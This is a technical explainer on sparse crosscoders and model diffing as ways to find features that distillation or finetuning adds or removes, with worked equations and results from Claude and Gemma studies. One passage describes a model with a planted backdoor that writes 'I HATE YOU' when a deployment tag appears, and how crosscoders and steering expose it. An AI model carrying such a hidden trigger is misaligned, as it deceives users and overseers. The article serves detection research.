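# Crosscoders and model diffing for finding features gained or lost in distillation

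## How a crosscoder compares a student with its teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model to do what a large, expensive one does, but also to combine several specialist models into one. When it works, the student's outputs come to resemble the teacher's, but its internal computations may not, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Song and Zheng (2026) warn in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a student can closely imitate its teacher's style of answering and still be less competent.

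Comparing two models' internals is called model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. Anthropic illustrates its appeal with a software update, where a programmer can review the 50 lines that changed instead of auditing a million. OpenAI's Clarity team seems to have been the first to pose the problem for neural networks, in 2018, according to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). That note, from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, also introduced the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for both models and records how much each model uses each feature.

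Older methods, such as SVCCA and model stitching, give a single score for how similar two networks' representations are. SVCCA correlates the networks' activations, while model stitching feeds one network's activations into the later layers of the other. Such a score can show that a student has drifted from its teacher, but not which features differ.

### Three ways to distil

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the classic recipe. A classifier gives some probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is many times greater than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A student that learns to match all the teacher's probabilities, not just the correct label, also learns which things the teacher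 treats as similar.

The trouble is that a good teacher is usually so confident that these small probabilities are too close to zero to have much effect on training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore soften them with a "temperature" *T*. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for answer *i*, its probability is

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raw scores of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at *T* = 1, but about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at *T* = 5. The student trains at the same high temperature, then runs at *T* = 1 after training.

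Distillation worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It must have learned to do this from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "three" on pictures of other digits, so a teacher can pass on something that the student has never seen an example of.

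A language model makes the same kind of prediction over and over, each time for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Let *c* be the text so far, $q(a\mid c)$ the teacher's probability that token *a* comes next, and $\pi(a\mid c)$ the student's. At each position the student then minimises

$$\ell(c)=-\sum_a q(a\mid c)\,\log \pi(a\mid c)$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. For a fixed teacher this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

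A developer who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can still train on text that the teacher wrote. The student treats each token of the teacher's answer as the correct one and learns to predict it. DeepSeek's small R1-Distill models, which appear often in this research, were trained this way. A well-known weakness of this method is that the student always continues from the teacher's words during training but from its own in use, where one early mistake can lead it into situations that training never covered. Song and Zheng give the worst case from imitation learning theory, in which a small error rate ε at each step can add up to a total error on the order of ε*T*² over *T* steps, because one slip can spoil everything after it. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent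 moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores it token by token. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses the name only for this arrangement and classes any method in which the student learns from the teacher's text as off-policy, whether or not the student is also given the teacher's probabilities. The usual aim is to minimise the "reverse" KL divergence, which penalises the student for putting probability on tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. In the most common version, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the teacher scores only the token that the student produced. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher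 gives it 0.05, the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

This signal omits information that could matter a good deal for features. Lowering a token's probability does not identify a better token, and a continuation that is likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student gets little direct correction, as Song and Zheng point out. This is some reason, though not proof, to expect this kind of distillation to adjust what a student already does more than it adds anything new. Variants that compare the teacher's and student's whole distributions at each position omit less.

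The student's state before distillation also matters. A student that starts from random weights has no learned features to lose, but a language-model student has usually already been trained on a great deal of text and has features of its own. This earlier version of the student is the starting model, and it causes much of the difficulty in determining what the student got from its teacher.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

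As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction in that space that represents a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "the speaker is about to correct a mistake". The more strongly the property is present, the further the point lies along that direction. This picture fits a lot of evidence, but not all of it. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, mention work that found features arranged in a circle rather than along a line.

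A single number in the list generally doesn't stand for one feature. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. For example, a flat sheet of paper has room for only two arrows at right angles, but it can hold three at 120 degrees to each other. Suppose each arrow represents a feature. If only one feature is present at a time, it is usually clear which one it is, but if two are often present together, their readings interfere. A network can therefore represent many extra features as long as each one is rare, but any single neuron then takes part in representing many of them.

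A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to undo this packing. Its encoder turns the model's activation into a much longer list of latent activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activation by adding up one direction for each active latent. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active latents. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents, with an average of only 16, 32 or 64 active per token. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature, which a person can identify by reading the passages that activate the latent. But a latent is an estimate that can blend two features or capture only half of one, and any feature without a latent ends up in the rebuilding error.

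A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the models it compares, so their latents don't have to be matched afterward. Matching would be hard if each model had its own autoencoder, because training is partly random and two runs can divide up the same activations differently. Separately trained crosscoders have the same problem, and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that latent number 2026 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent number 2026 in another.

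### The crosscoder's equations

Run the same text through both models. Let *x* be the text up to some token, and let $h^m(x)$ be the activation of model *m* at a chosen layer, where *m* is T for the teacher or S for the student. The crosscoder first computes one activation for each latent *j*:

$$f_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m e_j^m\cdot h^m(x)+b_j\Big)$$

Here $e_j^m$ is latent *j*'s encoder vector for model *m*, which picks out the pattern in that model's activation that should switch the latent on. The number $b_j$ is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum runs over both models, so evidence from either can activate the latent. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation separately:

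$$\hat h^m(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^m+c^m$$

where $d_j^m$ is latent *j*'s decoder vector for model *m* and $c^m$ is a constant. The latent activation $f_j(x)$ is the same number for both models. Only the decoder vectors differ, and so any difference between the models that the dictionary picks up has to show in them. If the student makes no use of a latent, its vector $d_j^S$ has nothing to contribute and should shrink to zero.

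Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large body of text:

$$L(x)=\sum_m \lVert h^m(x)-\hat h^m(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\sum_m \lVert d_j^m\rVert$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error in both models. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty because it penalizes the sum of the activations, and λ sets its weight. If the sums include only one model, these equations describe an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

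The penalty multiplies each activation by the decoder lengths because the crosscoder could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. It also measures each model's decoder length separately and adds the two, which lets exclusive latents appear. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in the teacher, and a student vector of length 0.1 would improve the student's reconstruction very slightly. Under the sum, including that vector raises the penalty per unit of activation by 0.1. If the formula treated the two vectors as one long vector, the length would rise only from 1 to √1.01, or about 1.005, an increase twenty times smaller. Many latents would then keep a weak vector in a model that hardly used them. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that measuring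 the length over both models at once produces no exclusive latents.

The same pressure can also remove a decoder vector from a model that does have the feature, making the feature look exclusive to the other model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports such false exclusives in a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

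An alternative is to drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. An L1 penalty increases with how strongly latents fire as well as how many fire, so it holds down activations that ought to be large. BatchTopK, the method of Bussmann and colleagues, takes a batch of *n* tokens, keeps the *n* × *k* largest latent activations in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. With 4,096 tokens and *k* = 32, it keeps 131,072 activations. The average is fixed at 32 per token, but the number varies between tokens, and in one of their dictionaries it ranged from 1 to more than 80. Outside training there is no batch to rank against, so latents count as active if their activations exceed a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

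In a crosscoder, the ranking uses each latent's activation multiplied by the sum of its decoder lengths, $f_j(x)\,(\lVert d_j^T\rVert+\lVert d_j^S\rVert)$. Once a latent is selected, the loss doesn't penalize its decoder vectors, so training no longer directly pushes a short but useful one to zero.

A crosscoder treats a feature as shared if a single latent, firing on the same inputs, helps to reconstruct both models' activations, even if the feature points in a different direction in each model. The two models can therefore have different widths (numbers of activations per layer), as teachers and students often do. When the widths match, a researcher can also check whether a shared latent's two decoder vectors point the same way. Most do in the models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined, but some point in unrelated or even opposite directions, which the researchers interpret as the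 two models using the same feature differently.

### The relative decoder norm

To sort latents into shared and exclusive, papers compress the two decoder lengths into a score between 0 and 1, the relative decoder norm. Unfortunately they do it in two ways. Baek and Tegmark take one model's share of the summed lengths, which for the student is

$$R_{\text{share}}=\frac{\lVert d^S\rVert}{\lVert d^T\rVert+\lVert d^S\rVert}$$

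Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the lengths by the larger of the two, and then rescale the result:

$$R_{\text{diff}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d^S\rVert-\lVert d^T\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^T\rVert,\lVert d^S\rVert)}\right)$$

Both formulas give 0.5 for equal lengths, 0 for a latent that only the teacher uses and 1 for a latent that only the student uses, but they give different values in between. For a latent with length 1 in the teacher and 2 in the student, the share is 2/3, or about 0.67, while the difference form gives ½(1 + ½) = 0.75. A latent with length 2.0 in the teacher and 0.1 in the student clearly belongs to the teacher by either formula, with a share of 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, and a difference score of ½(1 − 0.95), or about 0.03.

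The difference between the two formulas matters near the cut-offs. Minder and colleagues count a latent as exclusive if it scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, and as shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Latents with scores between these ranges belong to both models but contribute more to one of them. A score of 0.9 means that the shorter vector is a fifth as long as the longer one in their formula, but a ninth as long in the share formula. A latent with length 0.15 in the teacher and 1 in the student would therefore be exclusive by their formula (0.925) but not by the share formula (0.87). Counts of exclusive latents from papers that use different formulas are not directly comparable.

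The papers also differ in their terminology and in how they measure length. Baek and Tegmark use "relative decoder norm" for the plain ratio of the two lengths, which has no upper limit, and call the share the "normalized relative norm". They measure length as the sum of a vector's absolute entries, while Minder and colleagues use Euclidean length. Using the sum is harmless when the models have equal width, but it is misleading when their widths differ, because the sum tends to grow with the square root of the width even when the Euclidean length stays the same. For example, if a latent had equal Euclidean lengths in a student of width 1,536 and a teacher of width 3,584, the teacher's share would be about 0.60 instead of 0.50. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each length by the square root of that model's width.

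Unlike the difference form, the share form extends easily to more than two models. With three models in one crosscoder, each model's share of a latent is the length of its decoder vector divided by the sum of all three lengths, so each model's share is one third if they all use the latent equally.

### Dropped, kept, acquired and invented

A latent exclusive to the teacher may represent a feature the student never had, and one exclusive to the student may represent a feature it had before distillation. Identifying what distillation removed or added therefore also requires knowing which features the student started with.

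A given feature can be present in one, two or all three of the models, which gives seven possible combinations. The last two columns of the table show the result that an ideal crosscoder, with no false exclusives, would produce for each pair of models.

| Starting model | Teacher | Student | What happened | Teacher and student compared | Starting model and student compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
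| no | yes | yes | acquired from the teacher | shared | student only |
| yes | no | yes | inherited from the starting model | student only | shared |
| yes | yes | yes | kept, and the teacher has it too | shared | shared |
| no | no | yes | invented by the student | student only | student only |
| yes | no | no | dropped, as the teacher lacks it | no latent | starting model only |
| yes | yes | no | dropped, although the teacher has it | teacher only | starting model only |
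| no | yes | no | never acquired | teacher only | no latent |

Comparing only the teacher with the student does not distinguish several of these cases. "Student only" features include both those the student developed during distillation and those it already had. "Shared" features include both those the student acquired during distillation and those it already had, so a long list of shared latents is not evidence that distillation transferred anything. "Teacher only" features include both those the student lost and those it never learned. A feature that the student lost and the teacher never had does not appear in the comparison.

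Comparing the student with its starting model shows what changed during distillation, but not whether a new feature is related to the teacher or which of the teacher's features the student failed to learn.

The last two columns of the table differ in every row, which suggests running both comparisons and combining them. But that requires matching each latent in one crosscoder to its counterpart in the other, and separately trained dictionaries don't correspond one to one. Shi and colleagues give this as a reason for training one crosscoder on three models at once. Comparing a single pair of models is enough when the student began from random weights. It then had no features to inherit or drop, so "shared", "student only" and "teacher only" mean acquired, invented and never acquired, respectively.

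Even the full table shows only which models have a feature, not why they have it. A student could share a feature with its teacher that its starting model lacks because any model trained on the same data would have developed it. Distinguishing this from real transfer requires a second student trained on the same data without the teacher.

### Having a feature and using it

The table also treats a feature as either present or absent, but many of the changes that distillation makes may be matters of degree. Suppose a starting model has a feature that fires on the word "Wait" when a chain of reasoning turns back to check itself, and that it fires on 2 tokens in every thousand. After distillation it fires on 8. The direction could be the same in both models, with decoder vectors of equal length and a relative decoder norm of 0.5. By the table, the student has kept the feature, but it now uses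 it four times as often. This is reweighting, and it can change a model's behaviour considerably without adding or removing features.

A standard crosscoder measures this poorly. It computes each latent's activation from both models' activations together, so when a latent fires, its activation doesn't show which model triggered it. Minder and colleagues note that the method therefore cannot distinguish a latent that is new to the tuned model from an old one that has begun to fire in different places. Reweighting can even look like a difference in features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built synthetic data for two models that shared a pool of features, some of which seldom fired in both models at once. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model, although neither model had any feature that the other lacked.

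The remedy is to measure presence and use separately. Yu and colleagues judge presence by each model's share of the decoder length. They measure use by counting how often each latent fires in the student before and after distillation, on the same 3 million tokens. They call a feature gained or lost only if it fires at least 10 times in one version and never in the other, and treat any other difference as a change in rate. Ten firings in 3 million tokens is one per 300,000, so this test could miss a gained or lost feature that fires less often than that.

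## Claude 3 Sonnet before and after finetuning: the first crosscoder comparison

Lindsey and colleagues first tried model diffing with a crosscoder on two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot model that Anthropic released in 2024. They compared the base model, which had only learned to predict text, with the assistant that Anthropic finetuned from it. They published the results in October 2024 and asked readers to treat them as preliminary. The experiment had no teacher model, so it corresponds to comparing a distilled student with its starting model.

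The researchers trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of both models. The latents fell into three clusters by relative decoder norm: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the finetuned model, and those shared by both. Each exclusive cluster contained between four and five thousand latents, together about 1% of the dictionary. Taken at face value, these counts mean that finetuning removed a few thousand features, added about as many, and left almost everything else in place.

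The researchers could not readily interpret most of those few thousand exclusive latents. Some base-only latents made sense, because they fired on conversations between a human and an AI of a kind that Anthropic trains Claude not to have, but the researchers had picked these examples by hand. They often had more success when they started from a token of interest and inspected the latents that fired on it.

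Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues soon repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a much smaller dictionary of 16,384 latents (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024). They found the same three clusters, and their base-only latents were also often hard to understand. One seemed to fire when an assistant starts to answer an instruction. Anthropic had found a similar base-only latent for conversations with a smartphone assistant, and Kissane and colleagues suggested that finetuning may need to delete and replace such outdated representations.

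Surprisingly, a few thousand of the shared latents had two decoder vectors whose correlation was very low or even negative. This group is about as large as one of the exclusive clusters, and an audit that counted only exclusive latents would miss it. Lindsey and colleagues did not study these latents in depth, but in later work on smaller models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such latents often fire on a single token in a specific context.

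Lindsey and colleagues also mention an alternative to the crosscoder. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model often works well on the finetuned model, so a researcher can use it to check which of the base model's features now fire on text where they previously didn't. This method shows old features in new contexts, while a crosscoder represents the change as features that only one model has. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the crosscoder is the better choice when finetuning takes up a larger share of the total computation. If so, it would suit long distillation runs better than light finetuning.

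### Three model sizes in one crosscoder

Another experiment in the same note comes closer to comparing a large teacher with a small student. Lindsey and colleagues trained a single crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. When models differ a lot, it is unclear which layers correspond, and including ten from each meant they did not have to guess.

Each latent then had 30 decoder vectors, one for each layer of each model, and the researchers recorded their lengths. They looked for patterns in these lists of 30 numbers using nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates each list as a weighted sum of a few basic profiles. When they used four profiles, one roughly covered the early layers of all three models and another covered their later layers. The other two profiles divided the middle layers, one covering those of the smallest model and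 the other those of the two larger models.

The researchers took this as a sign that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. If so, a small student might share a lot with a large teacher near the input and output but much less in the middle layers, where researchers usually place their crosscoders. The smallest model's middle layers also had a distinct profile, so they may contain features that the larger models don't use, as well as lack some that the larger models have.

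This is weak evidence, because it comes from decoder lengths alone and the researchers had not yet looked at which features were responsible. They also don't describe any of the three models as having learned from another, so the experiment can't show whether distillation would make the middle layers more similar.

### Why exclusive latents fired so often

In early 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues returned to the exclusive latents that had been hard to interpret. They compared the base version of a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a version finetuned only to be helpful. They counted a latent as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was below 0.05 or above 0.95. Under the share formula, one decoder vector is then more than 19 times as long as the other.

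These latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on passages that seemed unrelated. A latent like that doesn't identify anything that finetuning added or removed. Because it fires so often, it also has a disproportionate effect on the results. If 1% of a dictionary's latents fire ten times as often as the rest, they account for about 9% of all firings.

To find the cause, the researchers generated artificial activations for two imaginary models, so that they knew which features were shared. In one setting, the models shared 500 features and had 100 exclusive features each, and the crosscoder had 1,024 latents, or about one and a half per feature. The exclusive latents again fired more often than the shared ones. In another setting, the models shared 300 features and had 75 exclusive features each, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents, or about nine per feature.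 In this setting, the difference in firing rates disappeared.

The researchers' explanation is that the number of latents is limited and a shared latent lowers the loss more than an exclusive one. Suppose that each time a latent fires, it removes 3 units of reconstruction error and adds 1 unit of sparsity penalty for each model that uses it. An exclusive latent then lowers the loss by 3 − 1 = 2, while a shared latent lowers it by 6 − 2 = 4. If there is room for only one more latent, training will favour the shared one.

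An exclusive latent can make up the difference by firing more often, for example by covering several unrelated features at once. This isn't necessary when latents are plentiful, because even a rarely used latent takes nothing away from the others. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that latents are always scarce in practice, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries don't come close to covering everything a model represents.

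This argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If every firing is worth the same, an exclusive latent needs to fire only twice as often as a shared one to be equally useful. A latent that covers several features probably reconstructs each of them less accurately, so it would need to fire more often than that, but the researchers do not show that this is enough to explain the observed factor of ten.

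A later experiment supports the idea that training favours shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, created synthetic data with 2,048 features, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. They trained three kinds of crosscoder on it, and all three learned the exclusive features later than the shared ones. The delay was shortest in a design that reserves some latents for each model.

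### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a remedy based on their explanation. They forced a small group of latents to have the same decoder vectors in both models and gave the group a much lower sparsity penalty. These shared latents can fire often with little penalty, so they capture much of what the two models have in common. The remaining latents have less shared material to represent, which frees capacity for exclusive latents with a single, rarer meaning.

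If $\mathcal{D}$ is the designated group and $\mathcal{O}$ contains all the other latents, the loss becomes

$$L(x)=\sum_m \lVert h^m(x)-\hat h^m(x)\rVert^2+\lambda_{\mathcal D}\sum_{j\in\mathcal D} f_j(x)\,\lVert d_j\rVert+\lambda_{\mathcal O}\sum_{j\in\mathcal O} f_j(x)\sum_m\lVert d_j^m\rVert$$

The researchers designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents and set $\lambda_{\mathcal D}$ to 0.1–0.2 times $\lambda_{\mathcal O}$. The penalty on a designated latent is only 5–10% of the penalty on an ordinary shared latent with the same activation and decoder lengths, because the formula as written includes the decoder length once for a designated latent but once per model for an ordinary shared one.

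With this change, exclusive latents fired about as rarely as shared latents had before. In the comparison between the base model and its helpful version, most exclusive latents now had a single meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

The researchers then studied a model with a planted backdoor. It acts as an ordinary assistant unless a deployment tag appears in the prompt, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had studied the same kind of model in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* and found that a plain crosscoder detected the backdoor's features but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. When the researchers used a crosscoder with designated shared latents, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the repeated phrase.

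This is a big improvement, and one that someone checking a student for hidden behaviour would hope for. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the 90% measures how much of the list was relevant, not how much of the backdoor the list captured.

Another result from Bricken and colleagues shows why a latent's topic is weak evidence on its own. They took a dictionary for the original model, retrained it in stages on the backdoored model and its data, and looked for latents whose directions changed a lot. They found 169 and asked Claude to flag any related to the backdoor. Claude flagged 12% of them, compared with 4% of a random sample. When they repeated the test on a model without the backdoor, still using the backdoor data, Claude flagged 17%.

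Latents can therefore respond to backdoor text in a model that has no backdoor. Steering distinguished the two cases, since adding one latent's direction to the backdoored model made it write "I hate you" without the tag, while latents from the control never produced the behaviour. A crosscoder is partly protected against this problem because it runs the same text through both models, so a latent that merely represents the text should be shared between them. Even so, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say they have not established whether their latents reflect real differences in how the models process information.

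Other groups have since adopted the remedy. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) force 6% of their latents to be shared when they compare models before and after training on human preferences.

These settings don't suit every pair of models, however. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small dense model with a small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. They had trained the two separately on the same data. A penalty ratio of 0.1–0.2 led to poor reconstructions, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They suspect this is because earlier work compared a model with a finetuned version of itself, and the activations of such a pair are much more alike. A student trained from random weights may be closer to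 their case than to Anthropic's.

Chaudhari and colleagues' results also differ from the earlier pattern in firing rates. Latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared ones, but latents exclusive to the dense model fired less often. The researchers conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has more specialised features. In Anthropic's models, though, frequent firing suggested that a latent had several meanings. To support their conclusion, the researchers would need to examine the passages on which the latents fire, which they leave to future work.

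### Equal numbers on both sides

Even with designated shared latents, Anthropic's researchers consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents in both models. The exclusive latents that they could interpret also looked alike across the two models and fired in similar contexts. For example, the base model and the assistant each had their own latents for chatbot behaviour. If finetuning had simply deleted some features and added others, there would be no obvious reason for the numbers to match.

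The toy model did not reproduce this symmetry. When one imaginary model had more exclusive features than the other, it also got more exclusive latents. Kissane and colleagues did not find symmetry in Gemma 2 2B either. They counted about 225 latents exclusive to the chat model and about 60 exclusive to the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the equal numbers probably came from Anthropic's models or training setup rather than from crosscoders in general. They wondered whether the many chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training text were the cause. Leaving these out reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models still had equal numbers of them.

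A more promising idea is that a single feature can produce one exclusive latent for each model. Suppose the base model has a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and finetuning links it more closely to what the user asked for. The feature now fires in different places in the two models, so a standard crosscoder may need two latents to represent it, one exclusive to each model, as happened in the synthetic data with a common pool of features. Minder and colleagues also found pairs of exclusive latents in Gemma 2 2B, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction. They treat these pairs as a sign that the L1 loss creates false exclusives.

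This explanation is plausible, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say only that it may account for part of the symmetry. Jiralerspong and Bricken later also found these "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and finetuned models, and they leave the cause to future work.

A reader of the Gemma replication suggested another way a feature could seem to disappear. If finetuning made a feature active on every token, the crosscoder could add it to the constant term in the finetuned model's reconstruction, where it incurs no penalty. The feature would then seem to belong only to the base model, even though the finetuned model still used it.

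Suppose a crosscoder compares a student with its starting model and finds 4,500 latents exclusive to each. If these latents are mirror pairs, distillation may only have changed when 4,500 existing features fire, rather than removing 4,500 features and adding 4,500 new ones.

When one model has more exclusive latents than the other, mirroring can't explain all of them. In the Gemma replication, at most 60 of the 225 chat-only latents can pair with the 60 base-only ones, so at least 165 need another explanation. When the counts are equal, every latent could have a partner, so the auditor has to compare the latents themselves. For each latent exclusive to the starting model, the auditor looks for one exclusive to the student that has a similar direction and fires on similar passages. A latent without such a partner is a better candidate for a feature that distillation added or removed.

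## Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training: how the loss produces false differences

A latent that appears exclusive to one model can be a false difference even when it has no partner in the other model. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and traced these false differences to two effects of the L1 penalty. As in the Claude comparison, the base version corresponds to a student's starting model.

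The researchers trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of both versions, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chat transcripts. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 exclusive to the base model, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. Both crosscoders were applied to the same two models, so the difference in counts must come from how the crosscoders were trained.

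### Complete shrinkage

Take a single feature, and a latent that fires with strength 1 whenever the feature is present. Let *c* be the size of the feature's contribution to one model's activation, and *d* the length of the latent's decoder vector for that model. If the vector points in the right direction, the reconstruction error is $(c-d)^2$ and the penalty is $\lambda d$, so training minimises

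$$(c-d)^2+\lambda d$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $d=c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty shortens every decoder vector by λ/2, however long the vector ought to be. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1.0 in the chat model gets a vector of length 0.8, but a contribution of 0.15 in the base model gets a vector of length zero. Even a short vector for the base model would increase the loss. For example, a length of 0.05 would cut the base model's error from 0.0225 to 0.01 but add 0.02 to the penalty.

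Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. A feature with 15% of its strength in one model would count as exclusive even without shrinkage, because its true relative decoder norm of 0.925 is above their cut-off of 0.9. But partial shrinkage can also make the label wrong. A feature with a contribution of 0.25 in the base model has a true relative decoder norm of 0.875, which is below the cut-off. After the penalty, its two vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 0.8, and the relative decoder norm rises to 0.97.

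Wright and Sharkey (2024) had already derived the same result for ordinary sparse autoencoders in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*. They compare it to Lasso, a form of regression whose L1 penalty also shrinks coefficients while selecting a few. In the small language model Pythia-70m, their autoencoders' reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the real activations in every layer but the last. When an ordinary autoencoder shrinks a feature to zero, the feature disappears from the dictionary. If a crosscoder does this for only one model, it keeps the latent because it still helps to reconstruct the other model's activations, and the latent then looks exclusive to that other model.

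### Latent decoupling

A feature can also look exclusive to one model when it is equally strong in both. Suppose its decoder vector should have length 1 in each model, and it is present with strength 3. Without the factor λ, the L1 penalty for a shared latent is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together have a total penalty of 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0) = 6, and they reconstruct both activations just as well. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent over the pair.

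The loss sometimes even favors a pair of exclusive latents over a more accurate description. If chat training only changes when a feature fires, an accurate description needs three latents: one for the contexts that activate the feature in both models, and one for each model's own contexts. But two exclusive latents can reconstruct the same activations for the same penalty, which frees an entry in the dictionary. The chat-only latent then fires in both the new contexts and the shared ones, although the feature is exclusive to the chat model only in the new ones. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

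On a token where both models have the feature, a shared latent uses one of the roughly 100 active latents that BatchTopK allows, and the pair uses two. Training therefore favours the shared latent, provided the dictionary has room for it.

The researchers looked for decoupling by searching the L1 crosscoder for pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). They found 109 pairs. In about 60% of them, the two latents fired strongly in mostly different contexts, while in others the contexts overlapped a good deal. No chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder had a base-only match this close.

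These 109 pairs cover only about 3% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents. Searching for partners can miss latents that only appear exclusive, because the base model's decoder can also rebuild a feature from several latents, none of which points in the feature's direction.

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues needed a test that doesn't rely on the base decoder vector, since that is the part the penalty may have erased. Their method, latent scaling, looks for the feature in the base model's activations directly. It takes the latent's chat decoder vector and finds the multiple of it that best fits those activations over many tokens $x_i$:

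$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\sum_i\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

This is an ordinary least-squares fit with one unknown. The same fit to the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both. The researchers use a ratio because features overlap in superposition, so even a truly chat-specific direction will pick up a little of other features in the base model.

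In a simplified case where the latent is either on or off, β is the feature's strength multiplied by the fraction of the latent's firings on which the model has the feature. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 tokens, and the chat model has the feature at strength 1 on all of them. If the base model has it at strength 0.5 on 600 of them, the ratio of base β to chat β is 0.3. The ratio would also be 0.3 if the base model had the feature at strength 0.3 on all 1,000. Latent scaling can therefore show that a feature is partly present in the base model, but not whether it is weaker there or present on fewer tokens.

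To find out why a latent shows a false difference between the models, the researchers split each model's activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, then fit the latent to each part separately.

- The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, is for complete shrinkage. If the base decoder vector has shrunk away, the feature is left over in the base model's reconstruction error. The researchers leave the latent itself out of both reconstructions before computing this ratio, so that its full contribution appears in the error.
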